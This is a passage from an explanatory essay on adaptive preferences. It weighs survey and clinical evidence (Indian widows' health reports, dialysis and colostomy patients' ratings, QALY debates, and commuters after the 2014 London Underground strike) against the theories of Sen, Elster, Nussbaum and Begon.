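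Srinivasan and colleagues also found, in a 2014 survey covering 333,104 people, that people of lower social and economic status reported more illness. They present this as support for Sen because status affects the answers, but we would expect the same result if nobody had adapted. The contrast at Singur doesn't seem to hold generally, since older widows in India's 2004 National Sample Survey reported about 13 per cent *more* illness than older widowers.

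These results rule out the strongest version of Sen's claim, in which deprivation hides so much illness that the poor look healthier than the rich. They are still consistent with a weaker version, in which deprivation hides enough illness to make the gap look smaller than it is. Suppose 60 of every 100 people without schooling are ill but only half of those 60 realise it, while 20 of every 100 graduates are ill and all of them know. A surveyor would record 30 ill people against 20, correctly finding that the poor are sicker but measuring a gap of 10 rather than 40. There is some evidence that self-reports do understate the gap. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* cites work by Wagstaff, who noted that inequalities between rich and poor tend to be larger in malnutrition and mortality than in people's own reports of their health.

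A better test compares each person's answer with a medical measurement of the same person. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, did this for people aged 45 to 85 in four Indian states. They found that 17 per cent reported high blood pressure, but 43 per cent had it, based on the average of three readings taken by survey staff. In Rajasthan, the figures were 3 per cent and 47 per cent.

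In Kerala both figures were 33 per cent, but only because two kinds of error happened to cancel out. Of every 100 Keralans, about 33 had high blood pressure, of whom only 14 reported it. Another 19 reported it but had normal readings, perhaps in some cases because medicine had lowered their blood pressure.

These large gaps are little evidence of adaptation. The interviewers asked people whether a health professional had ever told them that they had high blood pressure, and someone who has never seen a doctor can truthfully say no. High blood pressure also often has no symptoms. The Rajasthanis lacked a diagnosis, so the error was in *p*, their beliefs, and nothing suggests that they had stopped wanting to be well. Onur and Velamuri found that literate people were about 7 percentage points less likely to miss the condition. Women were slightly less likely than men to miss it, which is some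 evidence against the view that Indian women generally play down their illnesses, although the difference was only marginally significant.

People's own ratings of their health still have some value, since a person can know that she is unwell without knowing what illness she has. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* (Verma and Dash, 2021) cites a 1997 review by Idler and Benyamini, which found that in the great majority of studies, self-rated health improved predictions of who would die.

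### What a widow might mean by good health

A widow in Singur who eats last in her household and tires easily might tell an investigator that her health is good. She may have stopped wanting a strength she can't have, which would make her case the closest to the fox's. Or she may want it as much as ever but be so used to tiredness that it no longer bothers her. Asking whether she would like to be stronger would help tell these cases apart, for the same reason that a comparison exposed Bernard's habituation to his chatbot's short answers.

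She may also believe that every woman her age feels as she does. In that case she wants to be healthy, as people ordinarily do, but is wrong about what health is like. Just meeting a woman her age who had recovered with treatment might change her answer, and that change would be learning.

Perhaps she and the investigator use the words differently. *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* describes this as a difference in cut-points, the levels of health at which people switch from one word to the next. If "ill" means "unable to get up" to her, she can be exhausted and still say that she isn't ill. Official usage has varied too. In the 1950s, India's national surveyors counted people as sick if they had been confined to bed or unable to carry on their normal activities, but later they counted anyone who felt unwell. Researchers can check for such differences with vignettes, short descriptions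 of invented people whose health everyone in the survey rates. If the widow says that a woman too weak to fetch water is in good health, researchers need to interpret her description of her own health as "good" by the same standard.

Fear is different again, because it needn't change what she wants, feels or believes. She may know that she is ill and say otherwise because her son is listening and she depends on him. In the 2014 national survey, the head of the household usually answered for everyone, so some reports of women's "good health" were based only on what a man had noticed. Sen adds that a rural Indian woman asked about her personal welfare may find the question unintelligible, or may answer by describing how her family is doing.

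The 2.5 per cent figure is compatible with all of these readings. Ignorance has the best support from later surveys, but it explains differences between states better than the gap in Singur, where widows and widowers lived in the same place and presumably had much the same access to doctors. Lower literacy among women might account for part of that gap. The rest must come from other differences between the sexes, such as what they expected, how freely they could complain, or how old and ill they really were.

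### Satisfaction without a preference

The economist Mozaffar Qizilbash points out that Sen mostly writes about satisfaction, whereas Elster writes about preferences. Sen's wording largely supports this. He says that deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that society could change, without hope, resigned to fate, or willing to accept the established order as legitimate, and that measures of happiness or fulfilled desires can then understate their deprivation. He also mentions people cutting their desires to fit what seems feasible, which is close to what the fox does. But a person can be hopeless or resigned without any change in what she would choose.

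The Singur investigators never asked the widows to choose anything. A widow who called her health good might still have taken more food at the first opportunity, so the survey is poor evidence of adaptive preferences in Elster's sense. It can still support Sen's claim that satisfaction is a bad measure of how well someone's life is going. Elster's argument depended on how the fox came to dislike the grapes, but Sen needed to show only that a malnourished woman can report satisfaction, whatever the reason. He proposed looking instead at her *capabilities*, which are what she is able to do or be, such as being well nourished or avoiding preventable disease.

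Sen thought her perceptions mattered because they can affect how much she gets. He describes a household as people who gain by cooperating but also have to divide the gains. A woman tends to get a smaller share if she gives little weight to her own wellbeing when she thinks about her interests, or if her family thinks she contributes little. He cites Maria Mies's study of lace makers in Narsapur, whose work sold on the world market. They made the lace at home and regarded it as a spare-time supplement to their husbands' work, so they couldn't bargain for a fair wage. If the widow's contentment works the same way, it is a bad measure of her hunger and also one of its causes.

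### Judging a preference by its content

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who developed the capability approach alongside Sen, thinks Elster was wrong to judge preferences by how they form. As Begon recounts, Nussbaum observes that most people give up childhood dreams of being the world's best opera singer, often without noticing, and nobody distrusts the preferences they end up with. She thinks a preference is suspect when it is for something one shouldn't prefer. She keeps a list of central capabilities, including bodily health and practical reason. When a society decides what to provide, she would count a habitual preference for having something on the list, but not one for going without it.

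Nussbaum's example is a set of educational videos made by SEWA, an Indian organisation of self-employed women, to show women what else they could do with their lives. If the videos had taught women to stay hidden in the house or to believe that they were made for physical abuse, nobody would call the resulting preferences an improvement. She concludes that we approve of the real videos because we already value self-respect and economic independence. The example seems less decisive than she thinks, because a video teaching that women are made for abuse would teach something false, and a person who cared only about accurate information could also reject it.

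Serene Khader defines an adaptive preference by both its content and its history. It must conflict with basic flourishing, have formed under bad conditions, and be one we don't think the person would have formed under good conditions. The last condition excludes a nun's preference for fasting if she would have chosen to fast in any case. It probably doesn't exclude the widow's habit of eating last, since she would have had little reason to form it if there had been enough food for everyone.

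In the LibreTexts chapter on adaptive preferences, Ingrid Robeyns lists three mistakes that Khader warns outsiders can easily make. An aid worker might blame a woman's psychology when the obstacle is that the clinic is too far away. The worker might also overlook that she is trading one part of her wellbeing for another, or fail to recognise a good life because it belongs to an unfamiliar culture. Khader therefore wants practitioners to talk to people before deciding that their preferences are adaptive, and to look for a strategy with them.

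Adaptation seems to occur outside philosophers' examples. Robeyns cites Tania Burchardt's analysis of a large group of people born in Britain in 1970. Among sixteen-year-olds who were able to stay in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they did. But Robeyns also quotes David Clark, a development researcher who found only limited support for the adaptation argument and thought the evidence hard to interpret.

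Critics' more basic complaint is that such theories dismiss the judgment of people whom society already ignores. According to Begon, some of them accuse the capability approach of treating women in poor countries as defective agents. Elizabeth Barnes makes a similar objection on behalf of disabled people. Nussbaum's version also seems circular. She hopes that people across many cultures can agree on the list of central capabilities, but she counts only reliable preferences towards that agreement. A preference is reliable only if it is for what is on the list, so a woman's preferences don't count where she disagrees with the list.

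### What she wants and what she is owed

Begon replies that "adaptive" has two meanings. A preference can be *well-being adaptive*, which means it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, or *justice adaptive*, which means it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to. The first kind is usually irrational, but the second may be rational. The fox's preference is only well-being adaptive, because he deceives himself about the grapes but has no right to them. A kidnap victim who no longer wants to be free has a preference that is adaptive in both senses.

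Begon thinks the widows' preferences may be justice adaptive only. Following Khader, she suggests that a mother who gives her food to her children may be acting on what she cares about most, or sensibly making sure that someone will be able to look after her later. If her circumstances aren't going to change, she may have judged her interests correctly. But that doesn't mean she is entitled to less food or medical care than a widower who complains. A government can choose not to base its health budget on how content she is without calling her irrational.

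Begon identifies justice adaptive preferences by asking whether a person had the central capabilities when she formed the preference, whereas Nussbaum asks whether the person values them. If someone who has had other options joins a religious order and rejects material comfort, her opinion counts. A woman in a patriarchal society who rejects the same comforts without ever having had the chance to enjoy them gives us little evidence about whether they matter. The standard also depends on what people of the time could reasonably expect, so a sixteenth-century villager who had that much could have been as malnourished as the widows without having justice adaptive preferences.

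The distinction is useful, and it fits Breakey's point that an adaptive preference is a poor reason to limit what other people may have. But Begon's use of it is flawed, because she writes of the widows' "preference for malnourishment" when the Singur investigators recorded a rating of health, not a preference. Qizilbash's point applies to her as much as to anyone else who reads a preference into that rating.

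Begon also seems to treat the fox and the widow differently. She says the fox would be better off if he wanted the grapes *and could reach them*. By that standard, the widow would also be better off if she wanted good health and could get it. Begon excuses the widow because she can't get it, but the fox can't reach the grapes either, and wanting them would only frustrate him. The remaining difference is that the fox deceives himself and the widow, as Begon imagines her, doesn't. So the charge of irrationality depends on how the preference formed, which is close to Elster's view.

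Begon's method reduces the circularity but doesn't remove it. The method now takes into account the view of a woman who has had an opportunity and rejects it. But someone must first decide which opportunities are central and how much of each is enough, and Begon leaves this to the reasonable expectations of the people who draw up the list. A woman who has never had one of those opportunities can do little to persuade them that it is unimportant, even if she is right. Begon still considers her rational, but that may matter little to her if her view on this point doesn't count.

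### Whether adaptation is the fault

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, rejects the assumption behind much of this debate that being adaptive can make a preference problematic. He takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic for other reasons.

We can test this by varying whether a preference is adaptive while keeping the rest of the case the same. Suppose two women both want no schooling, although schooling would be good for them. One gave up wanting it because her village had no school for girls. The other grew up next to a school that would have admitted her, but an uncle convinced her that reading damages women's eyesight. Only the first woman's preference is adaptive, yet a friend would have at least as much reason to argue with the second. The would-be opera singer also has an adaptive preference, and nobody needs to argue with her. These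 cases support Dorsey, because they show that adaptation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a preference to be bad for the person who has it. False belief and lost opportunity explain what is bad about the preferences here.

Elster's argument about the official and the grapes is harder to reconcile with Dorsey's claim. Suppose the women of a village don't want a girls' school, but only because the village has never had one, and an official refuses to build one because they say they don't want it. Women who had tried school and disliked it could give the same answer with the same confidence, so the official's justification seems to fail because the village women's preference adapted.

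Dorsey could answer that the official's reasoning is at fault, not the women's preference, and that adaptation isn't the only thing that would undermine this reasoning. Suppose being shut out of school made the women want it far more than they would have if it had been open to them. Their preference would then be counteradaptive, and its strength would be just as poor a guide to how much they would value a school once they had one. The reasoning fails in both cases because the preference depends on the policy it is supposed to help decide.

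That answer seems right but incomplete, because it is still useful to know about adaptation. An official who learns that the women stopped wanting a school because they had none also learns that their answer might change if he built one.

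## Patients who rate their illness better than the public does: habituation

Health researchers, unlike the Singur investigators, often ask patients to make choices as well as give ratings, so their studies can show whether patients who say they are content have also stopped wanting something better.

Patients usually rate their quality of life higher than healthy people expect. In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that patients on kidney dialysis rated theirs at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people put it at 0.39. *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2005) cites similar gaps for other serious conditions. This mismatch is called the "disability paradox", a term that Begon, in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, traces to a 1999 paper by Albrecht and Devlieger.

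Researchers also measure how much people want to be rid of a condition. In a *time trade-off*, a person says how many years of full health would be as good as a longer life with the condition. If eight healthy years are as good to her as ten years of illness, the illness has a value of 0.8. Her answer compares illness with health, so it shows something about how she ranks them that a satisfaction report doesn't.

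The gap between patients and the public varies by condition. For severe Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel, *Patient and general population values for luminal and perianal fistulising Crohn's disease* gives average time trade-off values of 0.73 from patients and 0.65 from the public. For mild Crohn's, the values were almost identical, at 0.87 and 0.88. Pain reverses the usual pattern. In *A Reversal in the Public/Patient Discrepancy*, Damschroder, Muroff and colleagues (2005) found that pain patients gave pain a lower value than other people did. They had expected this, because pain has no clear outward sign and people who don't have it may underestimate it.

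### How a feeling fades

Frederick and Loewenstein, in *Hedonic Adaptation*, distinguish two ways in which a feeling can weaken. The first is a shift in the neutral point, the level that feels neither good nor bad. A man newly locked in a seven-foot cell is miserable, and a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once he gets used to his cell, it feels neutral, and he starts to care a good deal about the extra two feet. The second is desensitisation, which dulls all his reactions. A desensitised prisoner is also less miserable, but he has little interest in a bigger cell.

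A common formula for the neutral point makes it a weighted average of the past. If *X* is a person's situation and *AL* is her neutral point (for "adaptation level"), then

AL(now) = a × X(last period) + (1 − a) × AL(last period),

and in the simplest version her mood is *X* − *AL*. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how fast she adapts. Suppose a woman's health has always been worth 10 points, an illness cuts it to 4, and *a* is 0.5.

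| Month of illness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health (*X*) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral point (*AL*) | 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Mood (*X* − *AL*) | −6 | −3 | −1.5 | −0.75 |

By the fourth month her mood is −0.75, nearly back to normal. If a cure then restored her health to 10, her mood would jump to 10 − 4.75 = 5.25, a gain of 6 points, before fading again. If instead her neutral point had stayed at 10 and her reactions had shrunk to an eighth of their original strength, her mood in the fourth month would also be −0.75, but a cure would raise it by only 0.75. A survey of her mood in the fourth month therefore can't distinguish the two processes.

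Frederick and Loewenstein point out that the formula leaves out a lot. Some experiences stay pleasant or unpleasant however familiar they become, and a modeller can represent this by adding a constant. A single extreme event can also affect the neutral point for decades. Russian émigrés who lost their fortunes in 1917, for example, seem to have felt poor for the rest of their lives.

Both processes leave the order of her options unchanged. Being well still feels better to her than being ill, so only *h*, her response function, has changed, as it did for Bernard and his chatbot. But researchers also use "adaptation" for other kinds of change. Frederick and Loewenstein mention people with paraplegia who build up the muscles to handle a wheelchair, or who take up Scrabble in place of tennis. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* objects that psychologists have modelled all of this too closely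 on the senses, as though people got used to unemployment as they do to bright light. Someone troubled by a noisy street may stop hearing the noise, stop paying attention to it, or stop minding it, but she may also move house. If she moves, her life becomes quieter while her response to noise stays the same. Stronger arms likewise add to what a wheelchair user can do. Part of the recovery in patients' ratings may therefore reflect a real improvement in their situation, even if the illness is no better.

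### A week on dialysis

Patients might also report more happiness than they feel, either because they want to please the people who care for them or because they remember their good moments best. Riis and colleagues tried to avoid this by recording moods as they happened. They gave pocket computers to 49 patients in Michigan, most of whom needed about three hours on a dialysis machine three times a week, and to 49 healthy people of the same sex and race and similar age and education. For a week, the device beeped at random moments through the day, usually once every 90 minutes. At each beep, people rated the mood they had been in just before it, from −2 ("very unpleasant") to 2 ("very pleasant"). They answered about 40 times each on average.

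| Average mood, from −2 to 2 | Patients | Healthy people |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded during the week | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| The same week, remembered afterwards | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Imagining life on dialysis | 0.63 | −0.38 |
| Imagining never having had kidney disease | 1.16 | not asked |

The difference in recorded mood, 0.13 points, was not statistically significant, though the figures are compatible with a gap of up to about 0.3. Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by much more, about a full point, and to leave them in a bad mood on average. They also remembered their own week as worse than they had recorded it, which may make them a little too gloomy about other people's lives as well.

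Only 35 per cent of eligible patients agreed to take part in the study, and the researchers had excluded people who were blind or had dementia, some of whom may have been among the most seriously ill. Patients who declined did rate their typical mood similarly, at 0.74, on a short questionnaire. A more important weakness is that nobody had measured the participants' moods before they fell ill or in their first weeks of treatment, so the researchers had to infer that their distress had faded.

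Loewenstein and Ubel describe another test for exaggeration. Researchers telephoned people with Parkinson's disease and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. Half believed the call came from the clinic that treated them, and half believed it came from a university surveying people in the area. If people exaggerated their satisfaction when asked as patients, the first group should have reported higher satisfaction, but the two groups reported equal satisfaction.

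Patients can be in a good mood and still want to be well. According to Loewenstein and Ubel, many dialysis patients say they would give up more than half of their remaining years to have working kidneys. One possible reason is that patients overestimate how happy they would be if they were healthy. The patients in Michigan thought they would average 1.16 if they had never been ill, but healthy people averaged 0.83. Riis and colleagues suggest that patients imagine the joy of *becoming* well and assume it would last. In the invented example, this would mean expecting the jump to 5.25 to be permanent.

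A mistake of this kind probably isn't the whole explanation. In another study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, healthy people recalled good and bad events in their lives and considered whether their feelings about them had faded. They then gave higher ratings to the quality of life of someone with paraplegia or an amputated leg. But learning something about how they would feel didn't noticeably change what people wanted. In a follow-up, the exercise had no significant effect on how many years of life they would give up, or how great a risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability.

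Loewenstein and Ubel conclude that people care about things that mood doesn't measure, such as meaning and the range of activities open to them. Dialysis takes about nine hours a week and requires a strict diet. A patient can be cheerful on most days and still want those hours back.

### Current and former colostomy patients

After a colostomy, waste leaves the body through an opening in the abdomen and collects in a bag. Surgeons can sometimes reverse the operation, so some people have lived both with and without one. Smith, Sherriff and colleagues (2006), in *Misremembering colostomies?*, surveyed 195 patients by post, 100 of whom had since had their colostomies reversed, and 567 members of the public online. Jeong and Cairns (2016), in *Systematic review of health state utility values for economic evaluation*, list the study's time trade-off values for life with a colostomy: 0.84 among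 current patients, 0.64 among former patients and 0.63 among the public. A current patient would thus give up about 1.6 years out of ten to live without a colostomy, and a former patient about 3.6.

Current patients would make a large sacrifice to be rid of the bag, although their moods are similar to other people's. But they would give up far less than former patients or the public would. A change in *h* alone can't explain that difference, because people answering a time trade-off compare life with the condition to a shorter life without it. Habituation could still matter indirectly. If the bag no longer upsets a patient, she has less misery to escape and may sensibly give up less time to be rid of it. The public might not foresee this, but former patients should know it from experience, and their answers match the public's.

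Smith and colleagues suggest that former patients don't remember accurately and may instead apply a theory about what a colostomy must have done to their lives. Other patients do remember being worse off than they reported at the time. *Breast cancer survivors' recollection of their quality of life* compares women's ratings at the start of a trial with their later memories of that time. The remembered ratings were worse in seven of ten areas. The average score for ability to carry out everyday roles was 72 out of 100 at the time and 41 in memory.

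A later study by some of the same researchers supports another possible explanation. *Happily Hopeless*, by Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, followed 71 patients after a colostomy or a similar operation on the small intestine. For 30 patients it was permanent, and the other 41 could hope for a reversal. They filled in surveys one week, one month and six months after leaving hospital. On a scale from 1 to 7, average life satisfaction rose from 4.06 to 4.52 in the permanent group and fell from 4.44 to 3.95 in the temporary group. On a ladder from 0 (the worst possible life) to 10 (the best), the permanent group rose from 5.57 to 6.89 and the temporary group fell from 5.80 to 5.29. The declines in the temporary group weren't statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups' trends was.

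The former patients in the earlier study may therefore remember their colostomies quite well. Their colostomies were reversible, and if hope of a reversal kept them from getting used to the bag, life with it may really have been worse for them than for patients with no such prospect.

The result also complicates the idea that feelings fade through exposure alone. Both groups had lived with the same disability for the same time and reported similar symptoms, but they differed in what they thought they could get, which is part of the feasible set. Smith and colleagues suggest that people may put off the painful work of accepting a loss while they might still avoid it, or keep comparing the present with a better future. Like the fox, the patients in the permanent group seem to have become more content because an option was closed to them. But the researchers measured satisfaction, and these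 patients may have wanted a working bowel as much as ever.

The evidence for this is thin, because only 33 patients gave usable answers at both the beginning and the end. The researchers also dropped patients once their colostomies had been reversed, which had happened to 13 by the final survey. Those left in the temporary group were still waiting for a reversal after six months, some perhaps because of complications or delays, and disappointment could explain their lower scores.

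### Conditions people don't get used to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026), drawing on a 2023 review by the philosopher Avram Hiller, reports that most studies find disabled people rate their wellbeing somewhat lower than others do, and much lower for certain disabilities. This corrects the conclusion some writers have drawn, from studies like those above, that disabled people are as happy as anyone else. Hiller argues that discrimination probably doesn't explain the whole difference. He also finds strong evidence that most disabled people have good lives, so the public is still too pessimistic.

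The gap doesn't always close with time either. *Persisting Deficits in Health-Related Quality of Life of Colorectal Cancer Survivors* reports that some problems remained 14 to 24 years after diagnosis. However, only 55 per cent of the survivors contacted took part, and they may not have been typical.

Averages also hide differences between patients. The encyclopedia entry compares two hypothetical disabilities that do the same harm on average. One moderately limits everyone's range of limb movement, while the other does no harm to 98 per cent of people but leaves the rest totally paralysed and in severe pain. It would be wrong to discount a complaint from someone in that 2 per cent just because most people with her diagnosis have adapted and are content.

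### Response shift

Quality-of-life researchers call a change in the standards behind a person's answers a *response shift*. They usually distinguish three kinds, in which the person recalibrates the scale, reorders their priorities or changes their concept of quality of life. These are easy to confuse with one another and with a real change in health.

*Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* gives the example of a man who sees his doctor six months after prostate surgery. He rates his health at 5 out of 10 now and at 9 six months ago, because he remembers it as better than it is now. He thinks he said 6 at the time, when he didn't yet know how bad the symptoms could get, but the doctor's notes show that he said 3. His original ratings show an improvement of 2 points, whereas his hindsight rating implies a decline of 4. Researchers sometimes prefer hindsight ratings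 because the patient applies today's scale to both dates. But these ratings also depend on memory, and this man had forgotten how anxious he used to be.

The parts of response shift don't neatly match the four kinds of change. Suppose a keen runner loses the use of her legs and a year later rates her life as highly as before.

| What has shifted | What happened to the runner | Which kind of change it is |
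|---|---|---|
| Her scale | She feels as she did just after the accident, but has met people who are worse off and now calls that feeling a 7 | Scale recalibration (*h*), with no change in preference |
| Her priorities | She cares more about friends and less about sport | Adaptive if she stopped caring about sport because it was out of reach; otherwise perhaps a change of taste (*u*) |
| Her concept of a good life | She thought it required doing everything for herself, and now thinks it requires deciding how others help her | Learning (*p*) if she has found out what gives her the control she always wanted; a change of taste (*u*) if she now values something else |

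Recalibration does occur. Loewenstein and Ubel report that older people mean something different by "perfect health" than younger people do, and so report less decline than they otherwise would. But recalibration doesn't seem to explain why patients rate their own conditions so highly. In one study, people with and without diabetes or emphysema rated 26 other circumstances, from dandruff to quadriplegia, before rating one of the two diseases. The patients didn't give the other misfortunes higher ratings than people without the disease did, as they would have if they had become more generous with numbers. They also *ranked* their own disease as less bad relative to the rest, and using bigger numbers for everything can't change a ranking.

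The ranking rules out a purely verbal explanation, but it doesn't show whether patients know more about the disease or care about different things. It also compares patients with other people at one moment, so it can't show whether an individual's scale changes over the years. Hindsight ratings are meant to measure that change, but they have the problems seen in the prostate patient's case.

Menzel, Dolan and colleagues, in *The role of adaptation to disability and disease in health state valuation*, also break adaptation into elements, to decide which of them make a patient's rating suspect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these elements include learning new skills, changing one's goals, comparing oneself with different people, and getting used to unpleasant experiences. New skills enlarge *F*, so a higher rating that results from them is as trustworthy as one that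 follows a pay rise. New goals change *u*, at least if they are more than new means to old ends. New comparisons and habituation change *h*.

Whether these changes make a patient better off depends on what wellbeing is. If it consists of pleasant feelings, habituation is a benefit. If it consists of getting what one wants, swapping an impossible goal for a possible one is a benefit. If it consists of certain activities and relationships, whatever the patient's attitude to them, neither change helps much by itself, though new skills may.

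### Adapted and adaptive preferences

Some philosophers and health economists suspect that patients have adaptive preferences, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, and that officials should discount their ratings. Mitchell (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences, Adapted Preferences*, argues that this confuses *adaptive* preferences with *adapted* ones, which a patient has after getting used to her condition. She argues that none of the main accounts of adaptive preferences shows that an adapted preference is irrational. Much of what patients do is an ordinary human response to a changed environment.

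The dialysis patients fit her argument well. The fox belittled the grapes he couldn't reach, but these patients seem to overrate the good health they lack, expecting more happiness from it than healthy people have. The colostomy patients are less clear, because they would give up fewer years of life than other people would to have a normal bowel. If a patient cares less about a normal bowel only because she can't have one, her preference is adaptive in Elster's sense. But Colburn would object only if the cause had to stay hidden from her, and Breakey only if she held an unfounded belief. Nothing in the survey suggests either, and most people with a colostomy know why they stopped dwelling on it.

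According to the encyclopedia, Elizabeth Barnes objects to the view that a preference is adaptive if it is for something bad for the person. When a disabled woman says that her disability hasn't made her life worse, a critic who applies this view must already assume that it has, and then uses that assumption to dismiss her testimony, which is evidence against it. Barnes thinks dismissing her requires independent evidence. Begon quotes her warning that without it, talk of adaptive preferences can "simply entrench pre-existing biases".

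Nussbaum's revision of her list of central capabilities supports Barnes. An early version included the use of all five senses, which implied that no blind or deaf person could flourish. Since about 2000 she has asked only that people be able to use their senses, partly because she recognized how well many disabled people live. Anyone who had used the early list to identify adaptive preferences would have dismissed the disabled people who showed that it was wrong.

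Barnes's argument doesn't show that disabled people's reports are correct, and there may be independent evidence against them. The philosopher Dan Brock thinks that disabled people may do well by subjective measures, partly because of adaptation, and still miss out on valuable activities and some control over their lives. This claim is about what people can do, so we can check it without relying on how they feel. The encyclopedia quotes Connie Panzarino, who at 42 was mostly paralysed and couldn't swallow food unless someone had puréed it. She ran a therapy practice, owned her home, travelled, made art with her mouth, and took a blender to restaurants so that she could eat lobster with her friends. Even if habituation made her exaggerate her contentment, she still did these things. Her case alone doesn't refute Brock's generalisation, though, and few people have the help she had.

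### Whose valuations should guide health policy

Health services that can't pay for every treatment often compare treatments by the *quality-adjusted life years*, or QALYs, they produce. A year of full health is one QALY, and a year with an illness is multiplied by the value given to living with it. The choice between patients' values and the public's can therefore affect who gets treated. At the current colostomy patients' value of 0.84, saving the life of someone with a colostomy produces 8.4 QALYs over ten years, and reversing the colostomy produces 1.6. At the public's value of 0.63, the figures are 6.3 and 3.7. Using patients' values instead of the public's thus gives more weight to keeping people with the condition alive and less to curing or preventing it.

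Most countries ask the public to rate illnesses. Jeong and Cairns say the usual justification is that taxpayers fund the health service. Members of the public may also become patients, so they have a reason to care about both prevention and rescue.

A stronger argument is that patients' contentment can hide a loss. Loewenstein and Ubel warn that a government guided by happiness alone might not count a rise in paraplegia as a loss, because most people adapt to it. Elster's official reasons similarly when he withholds the grapes because the fox no longer minds. A health service that leaves people untreated until they get used to their condition shouldn't cite their contentment as a reason not to treat them. In Begon's terms, a patient may judge her own interests well and still be a poor guide to what she is owed. But this argument applies less to time trade-offs than to mood ratings, because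 patients who complete time trade-offs say they want to be cured.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman (2008) raised a different objection to the public's answers, arguing that when a sighted person says how many years of life she would give up to avoid blindness, her answer measures her fear of blindness. The dialysis study shows how wrong healthy people can be about life with an illness.

Cured patients might seem the ideal judges because they have lived both with the illness and without it. In *Measuring Health-State Utility via Cured Patients*, Nir Eyal proposes using their ratings to correct those of current patients. If being on dialysis is so good, he asks, why do people think it so bad once they are off it? For colostomies, he would multiply current patients' ratings by about 0.76, the ratio of cured patients' rating (0.64) to current patients' (0.84). He would apply a similar correction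 to comparable conditions that have no cure.

Menzel (2020), in *Bias adjustment and the nature of health-state utility*, replies that cured patients have biases of their own. They may forget how well they had adapted, and may want to believe that the treatment they chose was worth it. His more basic objection is that everybody with an incurable condition will go on living with it as an adapted patient, so correcting their values to match those of recovered patients who don't exist wouldn't measure a benefit to anyone. The ratio from the colostomy studies may also partly compare two different experiences, because people with reversible colostomies may adapt less than permanent patients. If so, multiplying a permanent patient's value by 0.76 would penalise her for having adapted.

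Menzel also doubts that a single number can measure both the value of improving a life and the value of saving it, as QALYs require. Suppose a woman with paraplegia says that nine years with full use of her legs would be as good as ten without. Her answer of 0.9 gives a cure some value, but it also makes saving her life count for less than saving someone else's. Yet she was only comparing two lives she might lead, and she may value staying alive as much as anyone does. If she protects herself by answering 1.0, the calculation gives a cure for her no value. Menzel considers asking separate questions for treatments that save lives and treatments that improve them, though some treatments do both and all of them compete for the same money.

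Economists have also tried to include adaptation in the calculation. *Making Everyone's Preferences Count* uses a model in which people judge their health relative to a reference point, so the same state can be a loss for someone who has always been healthy but normal for someone who has been ill for years.

Menzel and colleagues recommend a compromise in which neither patients nor people imagining themselves as patients set the values alone. Even if the public has the final say, they argue, it must first understand how patients rate their own lives and how far adaptation affects those ratings. This seems the most defensible position, because it corrects the public's ignorance without treating patients' cheerfulness as a lack of need. But it may not bring the two sets of values much closer. The healthy people who reflected on adaptation came to expect a better life with a disability, but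 would still have given up about as many years to avoid one.

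## Commuters after the London Underground strike: a constraint that taught them something

Healthy people misjudge life on dialysis partly because they have never lived it and can't try it for a day. Commuters can try a different route to work any morning, but many don't until they can't take their usual one.

On the evening of 4 February 2014, London Underground staff began a 48-hour strike over plans to close ticket offices and cut jobs. The strike closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of that time, and all had reopened by the morning of Friday 7 February. *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2017) used the strike to test whether commuters who had to change their route would go back to the old one.

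### Who went back

Most passengers paid with an Oyster card, a rechargeable plastic card with its own number, so the transport authority's records show where and when each card entered and left the network. For the working-paper version of the study, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used records from 19 January to 15 February. They kept only cards used in the morning rush hour on every ordinary working day and on at least one strike day, which left 18,113 commuters. The published version has a larger sample, nearly 100,000 according to Ormerod's *Mind the gap*. A commuter's usual journey was the pair of stations she used most often before the strike.

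Some people would have changed their route that month anyway, for example because of a new job. The researchers therefore measured how much less often affected commuters made their usual journey after the strike, and subtracted the corresponding change among unaffected commuters. The cards don't show where passengers change trains, which made it hard to tell who had been affected, so the researchers tried several definitions. All the figures below are percentage points.

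| Who counts as affected | Fall in usual journeys among the unaffected | Extra fall among the affected | Extra switchers among the affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who left her usual journey during the strike | 1.1 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| Anyone whose usual first or last station closed | 4.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Anyone whose journeys became at least 20 per cent longer or shorter during the strike | 4.0 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

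The last column covers only the 6,946 people who had made the same journey every working morning before the strike. A switcher is someone who made a different journey on Friday 14 February.

Larcom and colleagues prefer the first definition, which puts the share of switchers at 5.4 per cent. The network hadn't changed, so people unaffected by the strike had little reason to travel differently afterwards, and the first definition comes closest to finding no change among them. The second definition, which gives 2.6 per cent, misses anyone whose connecting station closed. But the first includes people who left their usual journey for reasons unrelated to the strike. A woman who started a new job on 5 February, for example, would count as affected and then as a switcher. The second is closer to a fair experiment, because commuters had no say in which stations closed. The true share may well lie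 between the two figures.

Affected commuters' journeys also became about 1 per cent shorter relative to other people's, a saving of about 20 seconds on an average trip of 32 minutes. This average saving includes the great majority, who went back to their old route. If the one in twenty who switched account for all of it, each gained nearly seven minutes a trip, which seems a lot. More than half of the difference came from the unaffected group's journeys getting slower, and the estimate shrinks by more than half if "affected" means that a station closed. Every definition gives a saving, but its size is uncertain.

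The switchers lost their usual route for two days and no longer wanted it when it came back. If this had been a case of sour grapes, Elster's reversibility test implies that they would have wanted the route again, as the fox should want the grapes again once he can reach them. Removing an option had changed their preference, and the new preference was apparently better informed.

### One trip, in numbers

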